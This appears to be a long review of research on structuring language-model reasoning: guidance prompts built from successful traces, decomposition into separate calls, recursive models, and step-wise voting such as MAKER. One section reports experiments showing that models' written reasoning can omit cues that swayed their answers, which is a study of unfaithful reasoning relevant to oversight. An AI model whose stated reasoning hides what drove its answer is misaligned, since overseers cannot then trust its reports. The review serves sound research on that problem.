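| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Decomposition | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |

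Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their own work from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and so do it mainly when they can recompute an answer. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not compare models with and without such training.

The fact that people do something more often than models does not show that models need to do more of it. Decomposition was associated with correct answers to almost the same degree in people and models. But self-awareness took up a larger share of people's incorrect traces than of their correct ones, partly because people who were struggling made remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." Instructing a model to reflect on its own limits might only lead it to make similar remarks.

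The human results also depend on how the researchers graded the answers. GPT-4.1 judged only 507 of the 1,346 human attempts to be at least as good as a reference answer. Grading a story problem this way is mostly a matter of checking the number, but grading a case analysis involves comparing transcribed speech with a written reference answer. A person's answer might be judged worse for reasons that have little to do with how well they reasoned.

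### Turning successful traces into instructions

To write guidance for a type of problem, the researchers first measured how strongly each element was associated with a correct answer. They used a standard statistic called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[ P(e, c) / (P(e) × P(c)) ] / −ln P(e, c).

P(e) is the share of traces that contain the element, P(c) is the share that are correct, and P(e, c) is the share that contain the element and are correct. NPMI is 0 if the element and success are unrelated. Suppose half of all traces contain selective attention and half are correct. By chance, 25% would contain it and be correct. If the actual share is 35%, NPMI is about 0.32.

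The researchers then treated each trace as a network in which one element can follow another, contain it, or occur alongside it. A program started with an opening element strongly associated with success, then kept adding the connection with the next strongest association, without repeating an element, until the sequence had seven elements. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each sequence into written advice, which they placed before the problem.

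For dilemmas, the sequence has three phases. The model starts with selective attention. It then builds an account of the dilemma from its parts while generating alternatives, ordering dependent decisions and choosing a strategy. Finally, it examines the decisive details while checking that its conclusions are consistent. Claude expanded this sequence into 1,215 words, with a goal and five concrete actions for each element. One action in the first phase is to separate considerations that could change the choice from details that are merely upsetting.

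The experiment used 15 models with public weights and 11 types of problem, with 50 problems per model and type. The model had originally answered half of each set of 50 correctly. GPT-4.1 graded new answers produced with and without guidance. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Figures for the intermediate types are simple averages of decision-making, troubleshooting and diagnosis. The last column also includes logic puzzles and factual recall.

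| Models | Well-structured | Intermediate | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only | All 11 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.9 | +2.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 | +5.3 |
| Middle five | +4.7 | −3.2 | +2.7 | +8.0 | +1.0 |
| Weakest five | −2.7 | −6.8 | +0.8 | +3.2 | −3.6 |
| All fifteen | +2.6 | −2.4 | +4.4 | +10.0 | +0.9 |

Guidance raised the strongest models' accuracy from 59.0% to 64.3% overall. Li and colleagues think the weakest models lost accuracy because following a plan with several phases is itself demanding, and a model that can't follow the plan while solving the problem does better without it. Training models to follow reasoning instructions might therefore help. The answer format may also have contributed to the losses, because every instruction required the final answer in a fixed computer-readable form. The effect of guidance also varied with the type of problem. Hermes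 3, one of the weakest models, gained 30 points on dilemmas and lost 36 on story problems.

These gains are much smaller than the ones that first attracted attention. The first version of the study reported improvements of "up to 60%", while the abstract that Li and colleagues published for the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 gives "up to 26.7%". The 60% was a relative improvement for two of the models on dilemmas. Each had initially solved half of its problems, so accuracy rose by 30 points, from about 50% to 80%. The first version also left out design problems, on which every model scored zero with guidance. That looks more like a fault in the prompt or the grading than a result about reasoning. In the new version, guidance lowered accuracy on design problems by 2.7 points on average.

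The first version probably also had a statistical problem. Most of its percentages are multiples of four, as they would be if each model started with exactly 25 correct and 25 incorrect answers, so it seems to have compared the guided answers with those original ones. A model that is usually right will correct many of its 25 failures by trying again and lose few of its 25 successes, so its score will rise even without guidance. For the same reason, the score of a model that is usually wrong will tend to fall. The first version reported this same pattern, with strong models gaining and weak ones losing, as the effect of guidance. In the new version, the strongest models scored 59.0% without guidance rather than 50%, which suggests that they answered the problems afresh and that the comparison is fairer.

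### How much the structure contributes

Even in the new version, the large gain on ill-structured problems comes mostly from dilemmas. For the strongest models, the other two ill-structured types, case analysis and design, improved by 8.4 and 2.0 points. Their average, 5.2, is slightly below the gain on well-structured problems. Across all 15 models, the study reports a well-structured gain of 1.6 points in its text but 2.6 in its table. The table's rows average 2.6, so the gap between well-structured and ill-structured problems is 1.8 points. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

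"Accuracy" is also hardest to interpret for dilemmas. For problems without checkable answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the reference answers and the guidance. A model that follows Claude's advice to list the stakeholders, uncertainties and irreversible consequences may produce an answer that looks more like Claude's, and GPT-4.1 may then rate it as good as Claude's. The advice is sensible, so the answer may also be better. Only human graders or reference answers from another source could separate the two explanations.

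The researchers also compared guidance only with no guidance, so their results don't show which parts of the guidance matter. Each instruction contains a sequence of elements and several hundred words of concrete advice on the type of problem at hand. The researchers did not test the same advice in a random order, which would show whether the sequence matters, or a plain request to consider the problem carefully before answering, which would show whether most of the instruction is needed.

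The study itself contains some evidence against the sequence. The elements' presence predicted success most strongly on intermediate problems, with an average association of 0.298 on a related measure, compared with 0.217 on ill-structured problems and 0.091 on well-structured ones. If the elements caused the success, guidance should have helped most on intermediate problems. Instead, it lowered accuracy on them by an average of 2.4 points, and the strongest models gained less on them than on the other two groups. Perhaps models both solve the easier problems of a given type and write well-organised traces about them.

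The guidance for dilemmas doesn't closely match the diagnosis either. Models lacked verification, evaluation, goal management and self-awareness on ill-structured problems, but the seven elements recommended for dilemmas include none of these, nor decomposition. In the first version, the recommended sequence for dilemmas, drawn from DeepSeek-R1's successful traces, went from self-awareness through hierarchical organisation to decomposition. Both sequences came with large gains on dilemmas despite being so different, which is another reason to suspect that the general advice matters more than the particular sequence.

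It is also unclear how closely the guidance follows human reasoning, because the researchers took the sequences from successful model traces, not from people. On the 30 shared problems, successful human and model sequences had five of their seven elements in common, including selective attention and goal management but not decomposition. The experiment therefore tests whether models do better when they imitate their own successful reasoning, which partly resembles successful human reasoning.

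In this method, another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified each problem and the researchers supplied the instruction for its type, so the model being tested didn't have to choose the right habit itself. Li and colleagues note that models can follow a suitable structure when given one but rarely choose it themselves. The strongest models in the experiment were 2025 models with at most 70 billion weights, such as Qwen3-32B. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and may follow such instructions better or need them less.

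The researchers also examined 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models. About half made decomposition or verification a significant part of their design, compared with only 24% for goal management and 13% for self-awareness. The sample was shaped by the search terms and doesn't cover the whole field, but it suggests that researchers have worked most on the habits that are easiest to test.

### Tasks where writing out the reasoning lowers accuracy

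All these methods rely on a model benefiting from setting out its reasoning, but a model that copies a human way of working may also copy its disadvantages. People can get worse at recognising a face after describing it in words. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks of this kind and found that chain-of-thought prompting can lower models' accuracy on some of them too.

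Something similar happens when models have to infer a hidden rule from examples. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to work out the rules, some of which were invented. In poker, five consecutive prime numbers might beat three of a kind. Most models scored above 90% on the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%.

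To find out why, the researchers examined the failed traces of three reasoning models. Poor decomposition caused only 3% to 14% of failures, depending on the model and the game. Most failures, usually over 80%, happened while the model was solving a subtask. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as the suits of cards. Others included generalising from too few examples and inventing rules that the record didn't support.

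Jin and colleagues describe the process with a simple equation. Let *e* be the distance between what the model currently believes and the right answer. After step *k*,

e(k) = (1 − γα) × e(k − 1) + γε.

Here α is how well the subquestion addresses the remaining error, from 1 (perfect) through 0 (irrelevant) to −1 (completely misleading). γ is how far the model shifts its belief at each step, and ε is the random error that its answer to the subquestion adds each time. With γ at 0.5, and leaving ε aside, a perfect subquestion halves the remaining error, an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, and a completely misleading one increases it by half.

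They use this to derive an optimal number of steps, beyond which the expected error rises. If γ and the average α stay constant, the error from noise levels off as the steps continue, so any later rise must come from an additional term, which represents variation in the quality of the subquestions. The equation is more useful as a reminder that a longer trace helps only if its steps address what is still wrong.

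The same study offers some of the better evidence for imposing a structure. The researchers gave reasoning models a template with three phases: identify the relevant cards or pieces, propose rules, and check the rules against new cases. They also tried worked examples that avoid arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Combining all three usually worked best and raised accuracy on several of the invented chess and dice rules by 20% to 40%. In chess, the template helped more than either of the other measures, although only 4% to 6% of chess failures involved poor decomposition. A good structure apparently also prevents some mistakes within the steps, perhaps because the template includes a check.

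The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer work finds similar patterns. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of a trace, peaks, and then falls. Models tend to write too much about easy problems and too little about hard ones. According to work summarised in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. The same paper cites a finding that when reasoning models attempted hard problems such as those in AIME, incorrect answers involved 418% more switches between lines of thought than correct ones. These models were abandoning promising approaches too early, although willingness to revise a plan is a useful human habit.

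The effect depends heavily on the task. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes earlier work that found chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with mathematics and symbol manipulation. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common-sense questions, extra reasoning helped models understand what a speaker meant in a social situation, but it led them to abandon correct first answers on some physics and wording puzzles. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B did better with its reasoning mode off when given one example. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with reasoning on or off on four of the easier tasks.

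On questions about what other people believe or intend, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer. They often worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, trying to justify one of them. Capping the length of the reasoning helped, and so did making the model reach its own answer before matching it to the options. The second remedy is an instruction about the order of reasoning, and it fits the finding by Li and colleagues that successful traces deal with the problem before the solution.

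These comparisons mostly switch a model's reasoning on or off, or change its length, so they don't show that decomposition in particular does harm. Long reasoning also clearly helps with some tasks outside mathematics. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to find the one button out of four that lit up red 90% of the time, while the others did so half the time. Players pressed one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then named the biased one. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both succeeded in about 61% of games. More reasoning made models considerably better at inferring the answer from the presses they had made, and made their beliefs develop more like people's. It helped them much less in choosing which button to press, and the best quarter of human players remained well ahead of them in those choices.

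Similarly, models that have tools can reason about a question instead of using a tool to find the answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a coordinating model did worse with explicit thinking than without it. In some, it tried to do a calculation in its trace and never ran the code that would have given the right answer. In another, it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it.

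## Splitting a problem across separate model calls

A model prompted to divide a problem still writes every step into one text, so each step can draw on all the earlier ones. A program that calls the model several times can control which text each call includes.

### One question in a single trace and in separate calls

Suppose a user asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and adds that they think the answer is no. In a single trace, the model writes a subquestion about when The Shins formed, answers 1996, writes another about Paramore, answers 2004, and concludes yes. The user's opinion stays in the model's context throughout, so it can affect which subquestions the model writes and which dates it gives, and the trace may never mention it.

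With separate calls, the first reads the whole message and writes the two subquestions. A fresh call then receives only the subquestion about The Shins, and another receives only the one about Paramore. A final call reads the original message and both dates, then answers. The user's opinion can still sway the subquestions and the final answer, but it can't change the dates. Each fresh call also has less to read, which matters more with a thousand documents than with one sentence.

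Separate calls don't share context. If a band broke up and re-formed, there are two defensible answers to when it formed, and an isolated call lacks the context to choose the one the comparison needs. A model working in a single trace could detect the ambiguity and rewrite the subquestion, but an isolated call can only return a date unless the program lets it report that the split was bad.

An early test by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, shows how much older models needed problems to be split up in some way. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was asked to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. At the lowest level of nesting, it got 66% right when its worked examples showed every step and 15% when it had to answer immediately. It got 14% when the direct version was padded with spaces, which allowed as much computation as the step-by-step version but no intermediate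 results. At the third level of nesting, even the step-by-step score fell to 17%.

EleutherAI then used separate calls to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions. This method scored 22% at the simplest level, against 2.8% for direct answers, but under 1% two levels deeper. The published prompt for combining results contains arithmetic errors (it gives 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38), which probably lowered the scores. On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, with or without worked solutions. Splitting a problem helped little when the individual steps were still too hard for the model.

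### The 2023 faithfulness experiment

The question about the two bands comes from an experiment run mainly at Anthropic in 2023. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, asked whether splitting makes a trace a better guide to what produced the answer. They compared three ways of reasoning:

- In *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in one call.
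- In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes subquestions and answers them one after another, also in one call.
- In *factored decomposition*, one call lists subquestions and fresh calls answer those that don't depend on other answers. The model then updates the list, for example by filling in a name it has just learned, and the cycle repeats until it signals that it knows enough. A final call answers the original question from the collected subquestions and answers.

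The model, built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require combining several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The same 14 questions served as worked examples for every method.

No one can observe a model's real reasoning to compare it with the trace, so the researchers used indirect tests. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, that half probably did little to produce it. The truncation score combines how often the answer changed at each cut-off point. In the corruption test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step, continue from there, and answer from the altered reasoning.

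The biasing tests put a misleading cue in the prompt. Either the user suggested a wrong answer, or the correct choice in every worked example was A. The researchers never saw the model mention these cues in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy points to an influence missing from that reasoning.

| Measure | Direct answer | Direct answer after worked examples | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one call | Factored decomposition |
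|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 72.8 | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation score | – | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | – | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Effect of a wrong suggestion (points) | −34.1 | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Effect of examples that always answer A (points) | – | −4.3 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, but its answers depended much more on the written reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the tests into one faithfulness score, on which single-call decomposition fell between the other two methods. The average hides opposing results on individual tests. Planted mistakes changed the answer three times as often with single-call decomposition as with chain of thought, yet a wrong suggestion from the user also harmed its answers more. Writing subquestions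 apparently tied the answer to the written reasoning, but only separate calls kept the user's opinion out of that reasoning.

The accuracy cost also depends on how misleading the prompt is. When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, factored decomposition was the most accurate method, at 72.6%, compared with 64.7% for chain of thought. With prompts that weren't misleading, its advantage over answering directly after worked examples came mostly from HotpotQA (83.0% compared with 77.0%) and StrategyQA (83.0% compared with 79.0%). On elementary science questions, it lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%.

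Some failures were predictable results of isolating the subquestions. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and asked it again unchanged. At other times, the collected answers supported two choices and the model picked one in the final call without giving a reason, so the deciding comparison could stay hidden even when every subanswer was visible.

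The truncation and corruption tests also measure only whether the answer depends on the trace, not whether it depends on something else as well. In factored decomposition, the final call has little other information, so removing a subanswer often removes a fact the answer depends on.

### What later models change

Two papers from 2026 bear on the trade-off, although both measure accuracy rather than faithfulness. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one model with systems of several calls on questions that require chaining facts together. The single model did better when both had the same number of tokens to think with. Without that limit, a system that makes more calls usually gets more computation too.

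The exception was badly damaged source text. The researchers tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with 1,000 thinking tokens on questions that link four facts, and masked increasing amounts of the context. The single model did better under light masking, the two approaches performed about equally under moderate masking, and a sequence of separate calls did better under heavy masking. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single model's lead but didn't remove it. This fits the 2023 result, in which isolation was worth its drawbacks once the prompt had become misleading enough.

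In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how isolating subproblems affects learning. They trained small transformers on nested arithmetic such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model learned from full traces, with the working for every subproblem visible. A recursive model learned from the same traces but saw only the current subproblem and passed only its answer up to the larger problem. The formal scheme comes from *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), by three of the same researchers. Special markers open and close each call, and if any call fails to return, the whole computation has no answer.

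With enough training data, both models were nearly perfect on new problems of lengths seen in training. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, the recursive model got 99.3% right and the full-trace model 24.5%. Beyond five times the limit, the figures were 76.4% and 9.7%.

The explanation starts from a simple assumption. Let *x* be the whole trace and Π(*x*) the part that belongs to the current subproblem, and suppose the correct next token depends only on that part:

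f(x) = g(Π(x)).

A model given only Π(*x*) has to treat a subproblem the same way wherever it occurs. A model given all of *x* could learn the same rule, but if training favours the simplest rule that fits the examples, that rule may depend on parts of *x* outside Π(*x*). Yang and colleagues prove that if the full-trace model's rule is shorter than any rule based on Π(*x*) alone, the model handles some subproblem correctly inside a training trace but gets it wrong when given that subproblem alone.

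They checked this by planting shortcuts. In one of six versions, a value deep in the trace always equalled the final answer in training but not in testing. The full-trace model gave that value as its answer 92.7% of the time. Across all six versions, that model scored 0.3% to 14.7% when the shortcut no longer worked, while the recursive model scored 86.0% to 99.7%.

This is good evidence that isolation can keep a model from relying on input it doesn't need, but the researchers knew the right division in advance and built the task around it. They assumed that g needs only Π(*x*), which is a form of Simon's near-independence. That assumption holds for nested arithmetic but not for the parcel errand. Large models have also learned habits from enormous amounts of other text, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

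### Repairing one step at a time

Separate calls leave a record of each step's input and output, which a developer can use to find the step that fails. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) turned this into a method in *Iterated Decomposition*, written at Ought, where it supported the organisation's wider case for factored cognition. A developer writes a simple program of model calls, runs it on examples with known answers, and examines the failures in a viewer that shows every call's input and output. The developer then improves the failing step, perhaps by splitting it further or giving it more context, and runs the program again.

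Ought tried this on three tasks that involved reading research papers. For the medical tasks, it started with the method in its own research assistant, which picked the single most relevant paragraph of a paper and had a model answer from that paragraph.

- For placebos in medical trials, accuracy rose from 71% to 98% at saying whether a trial used one, and from 25% to 65% at describing it.
- For the flow of participants through trials, it rose from 40% to 70% at identifying the experiments, from 55% to 86% at identifying the groups in each, and from 53% to 70% at reporting how well participants kept to the treatment.
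- For questions about papers on language processing, a test of whether the participant-flow method would work in another field, it rose from 38% to 69%.

On the placebo task, the original program misclassified 14 trials. All of them had a placebo, and the program had missed the clearest passage in each. The developers then built two of their own reading habits into a new program. One part identified the groups in the trial and checked whether any received a placebo. Another checked every paragraph for evidence and combined the results. Using the viewer, the developers found that almost the whole gain came from checking paragraphs. The part that examined groups kept classifying cases as unclear because participants might have known which group they were in.

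A list of keywords such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly, nearly as many as the full program, but described only 10% of the placebos correctly. More steps didn't always improve accuracy. When the developers added one that reread the selected paragraphs together and discarded some, accuracy on treatment adherence fell from 61% to 54%.

The test sets were small, with only 20 placebo descriptions, and the developers always had the right answers to compare against. Ought's main argument is about tasks where nobody has those answers. For those tasks, a viewer would still show each step, but a person would have to recognise a bad step without already knowing that the result was wrong.

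### Letting the model choose the split

In Ought's programs, a person decided where to divide the work. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves that decision to the model. The system stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python program instead of feeding it to the model directly. The model first receives only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and opening words. It writes code to inspect parts of the text, split it up and call a model on the pieces, for example once for every line. The program runs the code and returns a shortened version of the printed output. The model can then use the results to try a different split, until it stores a final answer.

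Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 in this role and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for calls on the pieces. In the table, "levels" is the number of layers of further calls the system allowed. The scores are percentages, or a comparable accuracy measure for the pair-comparison task.

| Set-up | Questions about code | Search through 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting a long list | Comparing pairs in the list |
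|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the whole prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt stored outside, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on document search only because the documents didn't fit into its input. Storing the text outside the model, without splitting the problem across calls, produced most of the improvement on that task, and an ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did slightly better still, at 94.0%. Further calls helped most on the list tasks, where nearly every line needs a judgment that can't be made by matching keywords.

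Qwen3-Coder, an open model, benefited less. On questions about code, it scored 66.0% with no further calls, then 56.0%, 54.0% and 44.0% as the system allowed more levels of calls. Its score for labelling the list fell from 48.0% with one level to 26.0% with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's frequent coding mistakes, which affect the calls at every level. Without an added warning in its instructions against splitting too much, the model also made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

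Wang (2026) repeated two of the tests with other open models in *Think, But Don't Overthink* and found clearer harm. When DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 read a long text directly, both found a phrase hidden in it every time. With one level of calls, DeepSeek's score fell to 85% and Kimi's to 90%. A second level reduced DeepSeek's score to 70% and left Kimi's unchanged. DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 seconds with one level and 344.5 seconds with two.

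On labelling a list, Kimi scored 86.6% directly, 60.0% with one level and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek scored 0% directly, 42.1% with one level and 33.7% with two, but the zero was a formatting failure. It had found the answers but put them inside long explanations. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so differences of five or ten points mean little, but Kimi's loss of more than 25 points is harder to dismiss. The lists were at most half as long as those Zhang and colleagues used, which may be why a strong model did better by reading them directly.

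One of DeepSeek's errors shows what lost context can look like. The task was to find "special magic numbers" planted in the text. With two levels of calls, the model answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which is a sensible answer for someone who has the question but not the document.

### Whether models still need a template

A template is a reusable plan for which parts a system has and how they pass information. It falls between a program that fixes every call and a model that improvises. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a template as a directed graph without loops, in which each node is a model or a tool and each arrow carries one node's output to another. Least-to-most prompting, for example, has one node that divides the problem and another that solves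 the parts. A planner based on theories of the brain's prefrontal cortex has six nodes, including one each for proposing actions, checking for errors and predicting what an action will lead to.

Liu and colleagues argue that psychology and computer science already contain many tested plans of this kind, and that borrowing one is better than searching blindly through possible designs. They say borrowing should also produce a system that people can understand, though the paper surveys existing systems and doesn't test that claim. They argue that even if models soon design better systems by themselves, known templates would still be good starting points for the search, and they expect it to often arrive at a similar design.

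They concede that many divide-and-conquer templates predate reasoning models, which can often break up a task and solve the parts without being told to. They leave open how explicit templates could help these newer models, but suggest exploring longer tasks and greater reliability.

Zhang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this. They tested GPT-5.2 on long problems made of interdependent parts, first by itself, then as a recursive model that chose its own splits, and then as a recursive model with hints on how to divide the problems. The table gives the percentage solved in each setup.

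| Set-up | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive, own splits | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

A strong 2025 model lost most of its ability in maths and computer science when left to choose how to split problems. The hints raised its performance above the original level. With them, the model reliably drew up a graph of the problem and used calls to solve each node in turn, much as a template would have prescribed. The large gains in logic and chess came before the hints, and running code may have contributed as much to them as splitting did.

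The problems suit this approach unusually well because they were built from linked parts, and the hints described how to use that structure. Someone who applies a template without knowing how the problem divides lacks this advantage. But a plan doesn't seem to have to match the problem perfectly to help. On the list-labelling task, showing GPT-5 examples of recursive solutions improved both its first attempt at a split and its final score, even when the examples came from an unrelated task.

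## Checking and correcting each small step

Dividing a problem into separate calls gives each call less to do, but it doesn't make the whole task reliable. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps succeed or fail independently, a task of s steps succeeds with probability p^s. With p at 0.99, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. A 1,000-step task, like assembling the thousand-part watch in Simon's parable, succeeds about 43 times in a million. For a million-step task to have an even chance of success, the error rate per step must be below about one in 1.4 million.

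Small improvements in p greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake. At 99%, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps correctly, and at 99.9% about 690. But isolated calls also make mistakes permanent, because each call takes the previous output as given, whereas a model working in a single trace can go back to earlier steps. A system of isolated calls therefore needs to catch a mistake at the step where it happens.

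### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built such a correction into a system called MAKER. It has three parts:

- Each call handles one step. It receives the method and the current state of the task, and returns one action and the resulting state.
- A program repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then moves on to the next step.
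- The program discards any response that is too long or has the wrong format, and samples another.

To see how much the voting helps, suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning. If the wrong answer got w votes, the right one got w + k, so the sequence has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote produces a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. Whatever w is, the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as the second. Since every winning sequence has one such mirror image, the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, which gives

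P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power s gives the chance that the whole task succeeds. The table shows the result for a million steps with p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all million steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
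| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

With about four times as many calls, a task that would certainly fail becomes almost certain to succeed. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so k = 6 would be enough for a billion steps.

Voting works best when the steps are small, because only identical answers count as votes for the same thing. If each call produces m steps in a row, all m must be right for it to count toward the right answer. For a given k, the expected cost rises by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). When p is 0.99, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

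### A million moves without an error

The researchers tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, reports in its summary *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks when they wrote out the whole solution themselves.

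Every prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

Before the full run, the researchers measured each model's error rate on a sample of steps and used the formula to find the smallest k that gave a 95% chance of overall success. The table shows some of the estimates from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

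| Model | Errors per 100 steps | Lead needed (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6 | 6 | $1,700 |
| Qwen3 | 23.4 | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.7 | 6 | $14,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.9 | 6 | $22,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4 | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | none works | – |

The cheapest model was one of the smallest, though the even smaller Llama model failed at every step. For the full run, the researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model. It cost more than gpt-oss-20B but thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models, and OpenAI's service was more reliable for millions of calls. GPT-4.1-mini erred in roughly one of every 1,000 short responses, so k = 3 was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

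Discarding bad responses barely changed the average error rate, because such responses were rare, but it reduced errors that clustered on particular steps. Once a response exceeded about 700 tokens, the chance that it was wrong rose to about one in ten. In one example, the model misread which disks it could move and found three legal moves where the method should have left exactly one. It then kept second-guessing itself ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") until it ran out of tokens. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when a program tried to repair badly formatted answers, and lower when it discarded them.

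Even so, step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Several responses read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 onto it. They placed disk 13 at different positions in the new list, which split the wrong votes between two answers. The right answer won, but the step shows that calls can make the same misreading without seeing each other's output.

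### When the calls share a mistake

When p is below one half, the formula implies that the right answer becomes less likely to win as k increases. Suppose the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With k = 4, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 1.5^4), or about 16%, compared with 40% for a single call. Increasing k to 10 makes the system more consistent but reduces the right answer's chance to under 2%.

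The damage depends on the wrong answers agreeing. If the other 60% were split equally among three different mistakes, the right answer would still be the most common and would usually win. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. The parcel errand breaks this rule because calls given the walking and queuing times, but not the post office's opening hours, will all agree on the wrong answer of fifty minutes, however many calls are made.

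Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found the same problem in a puzzle where every call has all the information it needs. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces face each other along a row with one empty cell and must swap places by sliding and jumping. The prompt again supplied the method. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces of each colour, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Typically it chose the right move but left out a piece when copying a long block of identical ones. The table gives the percentage of puzzles it solved.

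| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| One move per call, with voting (k = 3) | 76 | 16 | 0 |
| Voting plus lookahead | 100 | 56 | 76 |

In the last method, the program samples several answers for a move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model write out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the previous one. The program discards any continuation that contradicts the move already made and takes a vote among the rest.

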